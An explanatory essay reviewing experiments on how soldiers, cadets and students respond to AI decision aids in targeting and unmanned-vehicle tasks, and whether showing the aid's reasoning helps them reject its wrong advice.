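Unlike the matched civilians, the cadets responded to the sentence about testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested software would be sensible in service, since it is usually better. But information about testing applies equally to every nomination the aid makes, so it cannot help an operator identify which one is wrong.

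### Random advice about drone strikes

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in two experiments at the University of California, Merced, and Penn State. The first had 135 students in a laboratory, and the second had 423 people online. According to the Houston Herald, the researchers began by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They explained that failing to identify an enemy could lead to civilian deaths and that mistaking a civilian for an enemy would kill an innocent person.

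In each round, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemy or civilian. After they made an identification, the AI gave random advice in a conversational tone, either agreeing or answering with something like "I think this image had an ally symbol." Participants then had two chances to keep or change their decision while the AI commented on what they were doing.

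When the AI disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, and the Houston Herald reports that accuracy fell to around 50% after they followed the AI. The 50% figure probably covers only the rounds in which the AI disagreed. The AI's advice was random, so it would have agreed with participants about half the time and left their accuracy in those rounds unchanged, which puts accuracy over all rounds at about 57%. Either way, participants would have done better by ignoring the AI.

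The AI's remarks may have persuaded participants partly because they resembled a witness's account, although they contained nothing that participants could check. How intelligent participants thought the AI was mattered more than how realistic the speaker was. A physical robot had about the same influence as its image on a screen, and a human-like virtual robot was only slightly more persuasive than plain text (67.9% against 65.1%).

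Participants who changed their minds did not become significantly more confident in their answer. They seem to have deferred to the aid without being convinced or trusting it much. Those who kept their first answer after a disagreement lost confidence, even when they were right.

Participants changed their minds less often if they had first identified the target as a civilian. An operator who first judges a vehicle to be a lorry may therefore resist the aid better than one who first takes it for a launcher, provided the display does not show the label immediately.

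### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers found almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets watched 12 video clips of around 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached or walked past a colleague, using a mouse click to shoot. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

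The researchers filmed men and women in different clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels that imitated the output of recognition software and were sometimes wrong. A decision counted as right if it complied with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The experiment is unusually useful because it separates right from wrong decisions to shoot.

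Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted their own eyes. They suggest that an initial warning that labels could be inaccurate may have led some cadets to ignore them altogether.

But the cadets did not always judge correctly by eye. In the first series, they did much worse when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. If the published coefficients are from an ordinary logit model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, they imply that cadets looking at the sharper footage made the right decision about 93% of the time for the rifle and only about 29% for the camera. That would mean they shot the person with the camera in most of those clips. A correct label could have prevented some of these errors but apparently did not. If so, a display that gave cadets grounds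 to take the label seriously might have helped.

The 81 cadets saw 12 clips each and so made fewer than 1,000 decisions, which makes the estimates imprecise. For the sharper clips in the first series, the data are consistent with a correct label raising or lowering the chance of a right decision by about ten percentage points. The experiment can rule out the widespread deference that Holbrook found, but not a modest effect.

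### When people can check for themselves

| Experiment | Participants | What they had to go on besides the advice | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds to decide | Changed answer in 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | The same images, which they read much better | Changed answer in 14% of rounds with advice |
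| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 people online | Memory of symbols that flashed past | Changed answer in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | About 20 seconds of video of the person | No significant effect of labels |

The percentages have different denominators. The first two rows are percentages of all rounds with advice. As percentages of disagreements, they would be roughly double, about 46% for the public and 28% for the cadets. The range is still wide after this adjustment.

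One plausible reason is that some participants had better evidence of their own than others. Holbrook's participants had nothing left to look at when the AI contradicted them, whereas the Australian cadets could still see the person on the screen and the West Point cadets knew what to look for in an aircraft. The effect of difficulty in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment fits this explanation, though it was small. But the experiments also differed in the people they tested, the warnings they gave and how insistently the AI spoke, so comparing them cannot establish the explanation.

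If it is right, operators in different posts begin with different levels of trust in the aid. A gunner who watches a vehicle through a good camera may be more likely to disregard a correct label than to accept a wrong one. An analyst who receives a nomination built from intercepted calls and old sightings has little direct evidence to check it against, and so is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Extra trust could improve the gunner's decisions but worsen those of the analyst, who also has the greatest need to see the underlying sources.

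### Telling people why the aid makes mistakes

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran the classic experiments on explaining an aid's errors, reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain from Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

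The students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy. After watching it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, a pattern called algorithm aversion. But students who received an explanation of why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more.

The explanation increased trust in the aids whether or not they deserved it. According to the paper's abstract, reliance went up "even when the trust was unwarranted", although people often cite this result in favour of explanations. The explanation described a general weakness of the aid and made no claim about any particular slide. Knowing about that weakness made the errors the students had seen easier to forgive.

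Explaining an aid's weaknesses can lead operators to check its reports more carefully or less carefully. If operators are told in training that the aid sometimes mistakes long loads for missile tubes, some may look for logs whenever it reports a launcher, and catch more errors. Others may decide that the errors they have seen were understandable exceptions, and check less. The 2003 result suggests that the second effect can be strong. It doesn't rule out the first, and students who searched slides for a hidden soldier may not behave exactly like imagery analysts with years of practice. But a designer who gives operators a general account of the aid's weaknesses should measure their correct rejection rate before assuming that the account will make them more careful.

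Greater reliance may still help when an aid is much better than its operators. Students who abandoned a reliable aid because they had seen it make a few mistakes lost correct detections, and an explanation that restored their trust could have recovered some of those detections. The same explanation would have hurt their performance if the aid had been poor.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

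*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, comes closest to testing actual strike approval. It was published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026 and reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military had used for targeting, and they describe the result in their abstract as a "high-fidelity replica". The security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract in full in *AI for Military Support*.

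The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, outlines an experimental survey. Participants would read simulated cases and judge intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI tool or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or less because they worried about its limitations and about who would be accountable.

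*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes experiments in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which contradicts a common assumption in legal and ethical writing. Shereshevsky says scholars have repeated that assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

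Shereshevsky says the gap between the AI and the human analysts disappeared with more detailed information. The abstract reports only that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion. The most specific description of these features is in a reader's comment under Schneier's post. According to the comment, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the scenarios in the second came with three points of source data.

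If that description is accurate, the "explanation" was source evidence, one of the simplest things a display can add. An officer could learn that a claim rested on, say, an intercepted call and two sightings, but not why the software treated them as enough. Source evidence may well be the most useful addition for this decision, since an operator can consider whether a source is old or unreliable. But the result is weak evidence about the effects of highlighted image regions, confidence scores or written reasons, although papers call all of these explainable AI.

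### More approvals are not better judgments

The published summaries report how willing participants were to approve strikes, and they show that people became more willing to act on the system's advice. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions nominations that the researchers knew to be wrong, or how often participants rejected them, so these summaries do not show that source data helped anyone catch an error.

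Suppose officers approve 60% of strikes when a system recommends them and 70% of the same strikes when an analyst does. Adding source data to the system's recommendations raises their approval rate to 70%, so officers approve 100 more strikes per 1,000 recommendations. If the system is right 75% of the time and the source data raise approval rates equally for right and wrong recommendations, 25 of those 100 strikes are against wrong targets. If the data raise approvals only when the recommendation is right, all 100 are against correct targets. An experiment that records only approvals would give the same result in both cases.

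According to the abstract, the added features also promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". This is encouraging because an officer who thinks about the sources is better able to notice a bad one. But a careful officer can still approve a wrong target if all the information on the screen suggests it is the right one.

The finding of "no automation bias" needs the same care. The researchers compared approval of AI recommendations with approval of human ones. Someone who approves nearly everything would show no gap between the two, yet would also approve most wrong nominations. An officer who trusts human analysts too much may look averse to the AI when he is treating it with proper caution. Comparing the two sources cannot detect overreliance unless the experiment includes cases where the advice is wrong.

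The extra caution about AI was strongest where collateral damage was high. Many commanders would want that caution, because a mistaken strike does the most harm in those cases. If detailed information removes it there too, the information needs to provide something better, such as a higher chance of spotting a bad nomination. The published summaries don't establish that it does.

According to the same reader comment under Schneier's post, approval rates were higher among men, politically conservative participants and those who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. None of these traits makes a nomination more likely to be correct. If they affect approval, then approval rates partly reflect who is approving, and a rise in approval is an even less reliable sign of good judgment.

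The claim about explanations may also rest on comparing the two experiments, if the first showed source data to no one and the second showed it to everyone. Finding a gap in only one experiment is suggestive, but the participants or scenarios could also have differed. A stronger design would randomly assign people within one experiment to see the recommendation with or without the sources. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations and asks readers to treat the findings with caution.

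### From a survey to a strike cell

*Black Box Warfare* has the right kind of participants, which most studies in this field lack, but its survey setting makes it a weaker guide to how a strike cell behaves. Survey respondents decide a handful of imaginary cases, and nobody dies if they are wrong. The published summaries mention no time limit. A member of a strike cell may decide case after case for weeks with the same aid, under orders to keep up the pace, and with colleagues who have already endorsed the target. Press reports described Israeli operators approving Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect.

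The survey setting could bias the results in more than one direction. People who know that researchers are watching may think longer than they would at work, which would make them look more sceptical of the machine. They may also give the answers their profession approves of. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, warns that this social desirability bias is likely to be powerful in armed forces, because leaders set norms that shape how subordinates adopt AI. Officers may report more caution than they practise if their commanders urge caution, and less if their commanders promote a new system. Without real consequences, people may also approve imaginary strikes more readily than real ones.

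In his own experiment in October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust different kinds of AI in strategic decisions. They trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. He argues that officers probably draw on similar considerations at lower levels of war. That may be true of what they want from a system, but the experiment cannot show whether they would notice a wrong target nomination, because he did not give them any to judge.

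Surveys of this kind can still show that the source of advice matters to people before they have used a particular aid, and that the stakes of a strike change how much it matters. Differences between randomly assigned groups are also more likely to hold in the field than absolute approval rates, because everyone in the survey shares the same artificial conditions. This assumes that working conditions do not change the effect of the display itself. Participants in a survey may approve more strikes because they have time to read the source data carefully. Operators who have no time to open the same data may approve more strikes because its presence reassures them.

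The laboratory tasks have the opposite weaknesses. Horowitz and Kahn imposed a time limit and used a task with known right answers, but their participants could barely do it. Holbrook and colleagues gave participants a strong sense of what was at stake, but the adviser they used performed no better than chance, and no armed force would knowingly field such a system. Dobos and colleagues came closest to combining trained participants, visible targets and decisions that were objectively right or wrong, but they tested only labels.

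Experiments with the replica of the Israeli system could supply much of the missing evidence. Researchers could plant wrong recommendations and randomly assign who sees the sources behind them. They would not need many more participants. If 2,015 people each judged one wrong recommendation, half with the sources and half without, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to about 66% in the share of wrong recommendations rejected. A second version with a realistic time limit would show whether any improvement holds when participants must decide as fast as a strike cell.

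## What happened when unmanned-vehicle operators saw the software's reasoning

For about a decade, researchers who study unmanned vehicles have been running experiments in which they plant wrong recommendations, vary how much of the aid's reasoning people see, and count how often people reject the bad advice. These studies are the largest body of controlled military research on showing an aid's reasoning. Some report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

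These experiments are still an imperfect guide to targeting. Participants chose a road for a convoy or a vehicle for a search, and a bad choice made the simulated mission less safe, slower or less fuel-efficient. Nobody had to decide whether to attack someone, and most participants were students. The aids also worked from short lists of factors, such as hazard reports and travel times, so a display could show the actual reasons for the advice, whereas an image classifier has no such list. If showing reasons helps operators catch errors at all, it should help in these simpler tasks.

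### Goals, reasoning and projected outcome

Human-factors researchers use "transparency" for how much of an aid's goals, reasoning and predicted outcomes the display reveals. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided it into three levels, in what they called the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. They took the structure from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe the levels roughly like this:

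- Level 1, goals: the aid's current state, what it is trying to do and what it plans.
- Level 2, reasoning: why it chose this plan over another, given the conditions.
- Level 3, projected outcome: what should happen next, and how uncertain that is.

Each level of display includes everything from the levels below it. For the vehicle at the edge of the wood, a Level 1 display would show that the aid is looking for missile launchers and has nominated this vehicle. Level 2 would add the highlighted tube or the list of sources. Level 3 would add the likely result of a strike and the chance that the vehicle is something else.

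The model helps designers decide what to put on the screen, but it doesn't address whether an operator can check any of it, and adding levels does not guarantee that people understand more. Boyce and colleagues had students monitor a simulated ground vehicle that travelled with a squad of soldiers, and asked them what it was doing and why. One group saw only the vehicle's status, another also saw its reasoning, and a third saw its projections and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the situation. Only the group that saw status and reasoning trusted the vehicle more at the end than at the start. With only 45 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also received no advice to accept or reject, so the results bear only indirectly on catching errors.

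### A convoy and six wrong detours

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave people advice that was sometimes wrong. They recruited 60 participants, mostly in their late teens and twenties, through the University of Central Florida. Each supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. Icons on a map marked possible hazards along the planned route, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog. A commander sent text messages confirming some hazards and reporting that others had cleared.

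When the convoy approached a marked hazard, a software assistant called RoboLeader recommended a detour. Participants could accept it or keep to the original road. Meanwhile, they had to watch camera feeds for hostile figures and answer the commander's questions about the situation, with a new message arriving about every 30 seconds.

Each participant completed three half-hour missions with six recommendations each. Six of the 18 recommendations were wrong. The information needed to spot these errors was always on the screen, because the commander's messages showed when the original road was safe.

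The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three displays. The first group saw only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a new route. The second also saw the reason, for example "due to Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device). The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. The displays differ only in how much reasoning they show, so they are not the three levels of Chen's model.

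People who saw only the notice accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong detours. People who saw the reason accepted 1.14, and people who saw the reason and its age accepted 2.65. Six of the eight participants who accepted every wrong detour had seen only the notice.

All three groups accepted between 91% and 94% of the right detours, so the improvement did not come from rejecting everything. Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds while causing operators to refuse almost no extra good advice, which is what a designer of targeting aids would hope for. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small and people varied a lot. The data are compatible with the reason preventing between about one and just over three of the six wrong acceptances.

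The reason probably helped by telling people what to check. Someone who reads "Potential IED" can look for the commander's latest message about the bomb in the window directly below RoboLeader's. Without the reason, they would first have to work out which hazard prompted the new route. Wright and colleagues similarly suggest that the reason gave participants the confidence to overrule the software.

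Participants who saw the reason alone caught the most errors but rated the system's usability lowest, at about 41 out of 56, compared with 46 or 47 in the other groups. Their trust ratings were also the lowest, at 54 out of 84, compared with 59 for the bare notice and 62 for the reason with its age, although the gap from the bare notice was small enough to be chance. A buyer who chose between these displays on the basis of a user survey would therefore have rejected the one that showed the reason alone.

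Participants decided under little time pressure. They had 15 seconds to click a button acknowledging each recommendation, and all of them did so in time. The simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected the detour. They spent an average of seven or eight seconds on each wrong recommendation, whichever display they had, so seeing the reason did not slow them down. The experiment doesn't show whether the reason would help an operator who faces a deadline.

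### Why the age of a report did harm

Wright and colleagues showed participants the age of each report to encourage them to judge the quality of the information, since a warning from six hours ago deserves more suspicion than one from an hour ago. They also predicted that adding the age would increase wrong acceptances, and it did.

The results give little support to the researchers' expectation that the extra information would overload people. It was one short item, and people who saw it decided about as quickly as the others. They did not report a higher overall workload, and they felt less time pressure and frustration than people who saw only the reason.

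Wright and colleagues' explanation, ambiguity, fits better. The training told participants what the number meant but not how to use it, so they may not have known whether a four-hour-old bomb report was out of date or still the best warning available. Those who could not tell may have assumed that RoboLeader had already accounted for the report's age. A low number could also have made a cancelled warning look current. The same group scored higher on questions about its surroundings, which led the researchers to suspect that some participants had turned their attention away from the route.

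The harm varied between participants. Twelve people in the experiment got all 18 decisions right, and six of them were in the group that saw the age. It seems some participants found a sensible use for the age while others started deferring to the software. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have used the age differently because they had no instructions about it.

Targeting staff need dates to spot stale intelligence, so this result is not a good argument for hiding them. It suggests that the display or the training should also tell operators when a report becomes too old to rely on. No group in the convoy study received such a rule, so it is unknown whether one would have restored the benefit.

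### More information about the route

In the first experiment, participants knew about hazards only on the original road, and the researchers told them that the detour was at least as safe. In a second experiment, 60 new participants saw hazards on both roads, so RoboLeader gave longer reasons. A typical message listed a possible bomb, a possible sniper and dense fog, each with a letter for high, medium or low importance. The group that saw ages got an age for every item.

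The reasons now made no significant difference. Operators averaged 1.00 wrong acceptances with the bare notice, 0.90 with the reasons, and 1.50 with the reasons and their ages.

The table converts the averages from both experiments into rates. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages instead of individual scores.

| Display | Right detours accepted | Wrong detours rejected | d′ | c |
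|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards on one road: notice only | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Hazards on one road: reason | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Hazards on one road: reason and age | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Hazards on both roads: notice only | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Hazards on both roads: reasons | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Hazards on both roads: reasons and ages | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The study's rates are less encouraging than its abstract, which suggests that giving operators more information about their surroundings can offset the harm from badly chosen explanations. Among people with the bare notice, the extra hazard icons raised the correct rejection rate from 46% to 83%, but also led people to refuse nearly a third of the good detours. Their ability to tell good detours from bad barely changed, but they now tended to reject detours rather than accept them. Wright and colleagues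 reach a similar conclusion when they compare the experiments. They say the icons gave people more grounds to refuse a detour, so people refused more of both kinds. In a targeting cell, the equivalent would be fewer wrong strikes and many more launchers not attacked.

That shift also left little for the reasons to improve, because participants already rejected five out of six wrong detours. The reasons may also have become less useful. Participants had one hazard to look up in the first experiment, but in the second they had to weigh several hazards on two roads, and RoboLeader's list repeated what the map already showed. The importance letters showed how the software had weighed each item but didn't help participants judge whether it had weighed them correctly. Decisions about wrong advice took 11 or 12 seconds, about four seconds longer than before. Participants who saw reasons got about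 13 of 18 decisions right, compared with nearly 16 in the first experiment.

The two experiments used different people, who were not randomly assigned between them, so comparisons across the experiments are weaker than comparisons within each one. In the second experiment, participants with smaller working memory accepted more wrong detours, whichever display they had.

### Choosing between two vehicles

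In a second line of research, people choose among unmanned vehicles for a mission. Mercado and colleagues, from the same Army research programme as the convoy study, published an influential early example in 2016. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that participants in their study used the aid's advice more accurately when it showed more of its reasoning and projections. They did not decide more slowly or have a heavier workload, and their ratings of trust and usability rose too. Experiments at the University of Western Australia show how much the conclusions depend on counting accepted good advice and rejected bad advice separately.

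The most detailed of these is the 2024 study, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. On every mission they saw a map with a search area and two vehicles, which could be aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. They had to pick the better one based on how soon it would arrive, how easily others would discover it and how much fuel it would use. Percentages on the screen showed how much each criterion counted. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could make a vehicle slower or easier to spot.

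An aid called the Recommender listed the vehicle it recommended as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It was right on 75% of missions. Students had 25 seconds to choose, and afterwards the software showed whether they and the Recommender had been right. Each student completed 100 missions with each of the two displays.

The basic display had a table with taller rows for more important criteria. The fuller display also marked which vehicle was "better" and "poorer" on each criterion and added three bar graphs, one per criterion. Each bar showed the Recommender's final score for one vehicle. Symbols above the bar showed every condition the Recommender had taken into account and how much each had added or subtracted. A green border marked the better bar.

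When the Recommender left out a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from above the bar, and the bar showed the uncorrected score. When it miscalculated a condition's effect, the symbol was there, but the number beside it and the final score were wrong. Either mistake could put the green border around the wrong bar and the word "better" beside the wrong vehicle. The correct figures were on the map and in a separate window of alerts. To find the mistake, a participant had to compare each condition there with the graphs.

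These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels:

| | Basic display | Fuller reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

(One summary table in the paper has the two acceptance rates the wrong way round, but the detailed table and the text agree on the figures here.)

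The fuller display improved every measure except the one that matters most for catching errors, how often students accepted wrong recommendations. Per 100 missions, it led them to accept four or five more right recommendations, but they accepted about seven wrong ones with either display. Students had to judge a wrong recommendation about 6,500 times in all, so the study would probably have detected an improvement of more than five or six percentage points.

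In practice missions without the aid, the students chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. With the basic display, their overall accuracy was about 82%, so the aid did not help. The fuller display raised it to nearly 87%. But when the Recommender was wrong, students with the fuller display were right only 73% of the time, 11 points below their accuracy without the aid. The practice missions were few and may have differed in difficulty. Even so, students seem to have given up some correct answers because the Recommender recommended something else, even though they could see its reasoning.

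### Labels for how confident the aid was

The other 67 students also saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate, since in each block of 100 missions the Recommender was wrong on five of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 20 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

The researchers hoped that a label showing doubt would prompt students to check the graphs when an error was most likely. If so, labels and fuller reasoning together should have worked better than either alone. Students did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right recommendations and rejected 74% of its wrong ones. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of the right ones but rejected only 64% of the wrong ones, and they decided nearly two seconds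 faster.

But the labels had no overall effect on any outcome. With or without them, students accepted about seven wrong recommendations in every 100 missions. Greater caution after one label cancelled out greater trust after the other, and the students' ability to tell right from wrong recommendations stayed about the same. The fuller display did not change this. Students did not appear to use the graphs more effectively when the Recommender's confidence was low.

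If the students had wanted only to make as many correct choices as possible, signal detection theory suggests that they should have been much more willing to agree with advice labelled highly confident. They would then have accepted roughly six in ten of the wrong recommendations with that label, instead of just over a third. That policy may be reasonable for saving fuel, but an armed force that considers a wrong strike far worse than a missed target would want operators to avoid it.

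Confidence labels may help more when the low label marks advice that is usually wrong. The 2024 paper contrasts its result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Displaying the aid's confidence reduced automation bias among those pilots, but its low-confidence advice was correct only 25% of the time, so they could do well by rejecting it without further thought. In the Australian experiment, "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not.

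### Where rejection got worse, and where it improved

Two earlier studies in the same series also found that people were better at telling good advice from bad when they saw fuller reasoning. Participants in one study had a second task to do at the same time, and those in the other were under time pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues report that most of the gain in these studies again came from accepting good advice, and that participants became more inclined to agree with the advice.

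In *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that with more transparency, participants rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Sceptics predict this because they expect a reasoned answer to look more convincing even when it is mistaken. An armed force would have been better off without the display Bhaskara's team tested, whereas in the 2024 study fuller reasoning left errors as likely to get through as before.

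Gegoff and colleagues (2023) had a more hopeful result. Before each block of missions, they told participants how reliable the aid would be. When participants knew that the aid was less reliable, fuller reasoning helped them reject more of its wrong advice and less of its good advice, which people tend to reject when they distrust an aid. When participants knew that the aid was highly reliable, the reasoning did not help them reject more wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with a highly reliable aid may not have examined the reasoning closely enough to find the mistakes.

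That finding is a problem for targeting because an armed force will want the most accurate aid it can get and will tell operators that it is accurate, and both make operators less likely to read the explanation. Warning operators that the aid is unreliable when it isn't would be dishonest and would probably lead them to reject good nominations. A commander could more sensibly tell operators where the aid is weak, such as on imagery from a new region, although none of these experiments tested that kind of warning.

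Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable than these individual results. According to the 2024 paper, three reviews published between 2020 and 2023 found that transparency can go with more accurate use of an aid, without adding time or workload. Studies of experts in driving, nuclear control and ship navigation also generally report better performance. But those experts often supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation after another. A review that counts greater accuracy as success will also count the 2024 study as a success, because its participants accepted more good advice, but the paper cautions designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice.

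### What separates the convoy result from the rest

Only the group that saw a single reason in the first convoy experiment shows a large rise in the correct rejection rate without a loss elsewhere. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since each person in the group judged just six wrong detours. But the difference from the bare notice was large enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of it, and the contrast with the Australian results needs another explanation.

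A high error rate may make people willing to read an aid's explanation, but it can't be enough to make the explanation useful. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time and the Recommender a quarter of the time, and Gegoff's participants benefited when they expected more errors. But RoboLeader was equally unreliable in the groups where its reasons hardly helped.

The results differ partly because participants in some experiments had more room to improve. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw only a notice rejected 46% of wrong advice, so almost any prompt to think could have helped. In the second experiment the baseline was 83%, which left less room to improve. But in the 2024 study it was 72%, so more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations were still left to catch. The students had the information to catch them but rejected hardly any more.

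How much effort checking takes probably matters most. A convoy participant read the name of one hazard and could find what the commander had said about it in the window below. The commander was also an independent source, with newer information than the software had. In the 2024 study, the evidence of a mistake was a missing symbol or a wrong number in one of three graphs, and students had to compare the graphs with the map to notice it. The green borders and the word "better" gave them an answer without that comparison. Students who relied on those cues alone would be faster and accept more good advice but catch no more errors, which is what the study found.

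This account also fits the other convoy groups, in which people had either a number they didn't know how to use or a list of hazards to weigh. But it rests on comparing experiments that differ in many ways. Researchers could test it directly by giving the Australian students a third display that lists the map conditions the Recommender left out. If students then rejected more wrong recommendations, the earlier display had failed because its errors were too hard to find. If they did not, they were probably not looking for errors, and a better explanation would not have helped.

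## When an explanation lets an operator see that the aid is wrong

The convoy and Australian results suggest that an explanation must be easy to check, but that is probably not enough. An explanation seems to expose an error only if four things hold at once:

- The operator reads the reason and thinks about it.
- The error has left a trace in the reason, such as a highlight on the wrong object.
- The operator has independent evidence to compare it with, such as the image itself, another sensor or their own knowledge of launchers.
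- Checking the reason takes less effort than judging the image from scratch.

If any of these fails, the operator has only the label and an argument for accepting it. On a rival account, people hardly examine an aid's reasons and take its ability to give them as a sign of competence, so the argument may do harm. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one of them regardless of the explanation's quality.

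### Beer, books and law-school questions

Early experiments often found that explanations made people more accurate. But the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, so anyone who agreed with it more often would have improved. In one study of nutrition judgments, people alone were right 46% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 74%.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. About 100 people worked in each condition. Some had no help, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others saw both of these and an explanation.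 The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and for law questions it was a short argument one of the researchers had prepared.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People shown the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the answer and confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

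The researchers then found that, on beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The rival account predicts this, because an explanation that impresses people without informing them should make them more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

On book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. The software also told participants after every answer whether they had been right, so they could soon learn to doubt the AI.

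The participants' comments suggest why they caught so few errors. In the comments the researchers coded, 29 people said they used the explanation to read faster, and only 17, about 5%, said they used it to check the AI's reasoning. An imagery analyst with a long queue could easily use a highlight the same way, to decide which parts of the frame to look at and which to skip.

### Mazes with a marked route

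Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people are not bound to behave like this, because they weigh up whether checking is worth the effort. A person can accept the advice, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the advice. Accepting takes almost no effort, but the advice is sometimes wrong. In most earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no added reason to check. If this is right, explanations should prevent more errors when the task is laborious, the explanation is quick to check and the reward for a right answer is large.

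In five online studies, a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The published estimates appear to be log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, and the table converts them on that assumption. The odds are the number of wrong suggestions a person accepts for each one they reject.

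| Comparison | How many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No route against drawn route, easy maze | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No route against drawn route, medium maze | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No route against drawn route, hard maze | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Written directions against drawn route, medium maze | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written directions against drawn route, hard maze | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
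| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents, hard maze | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

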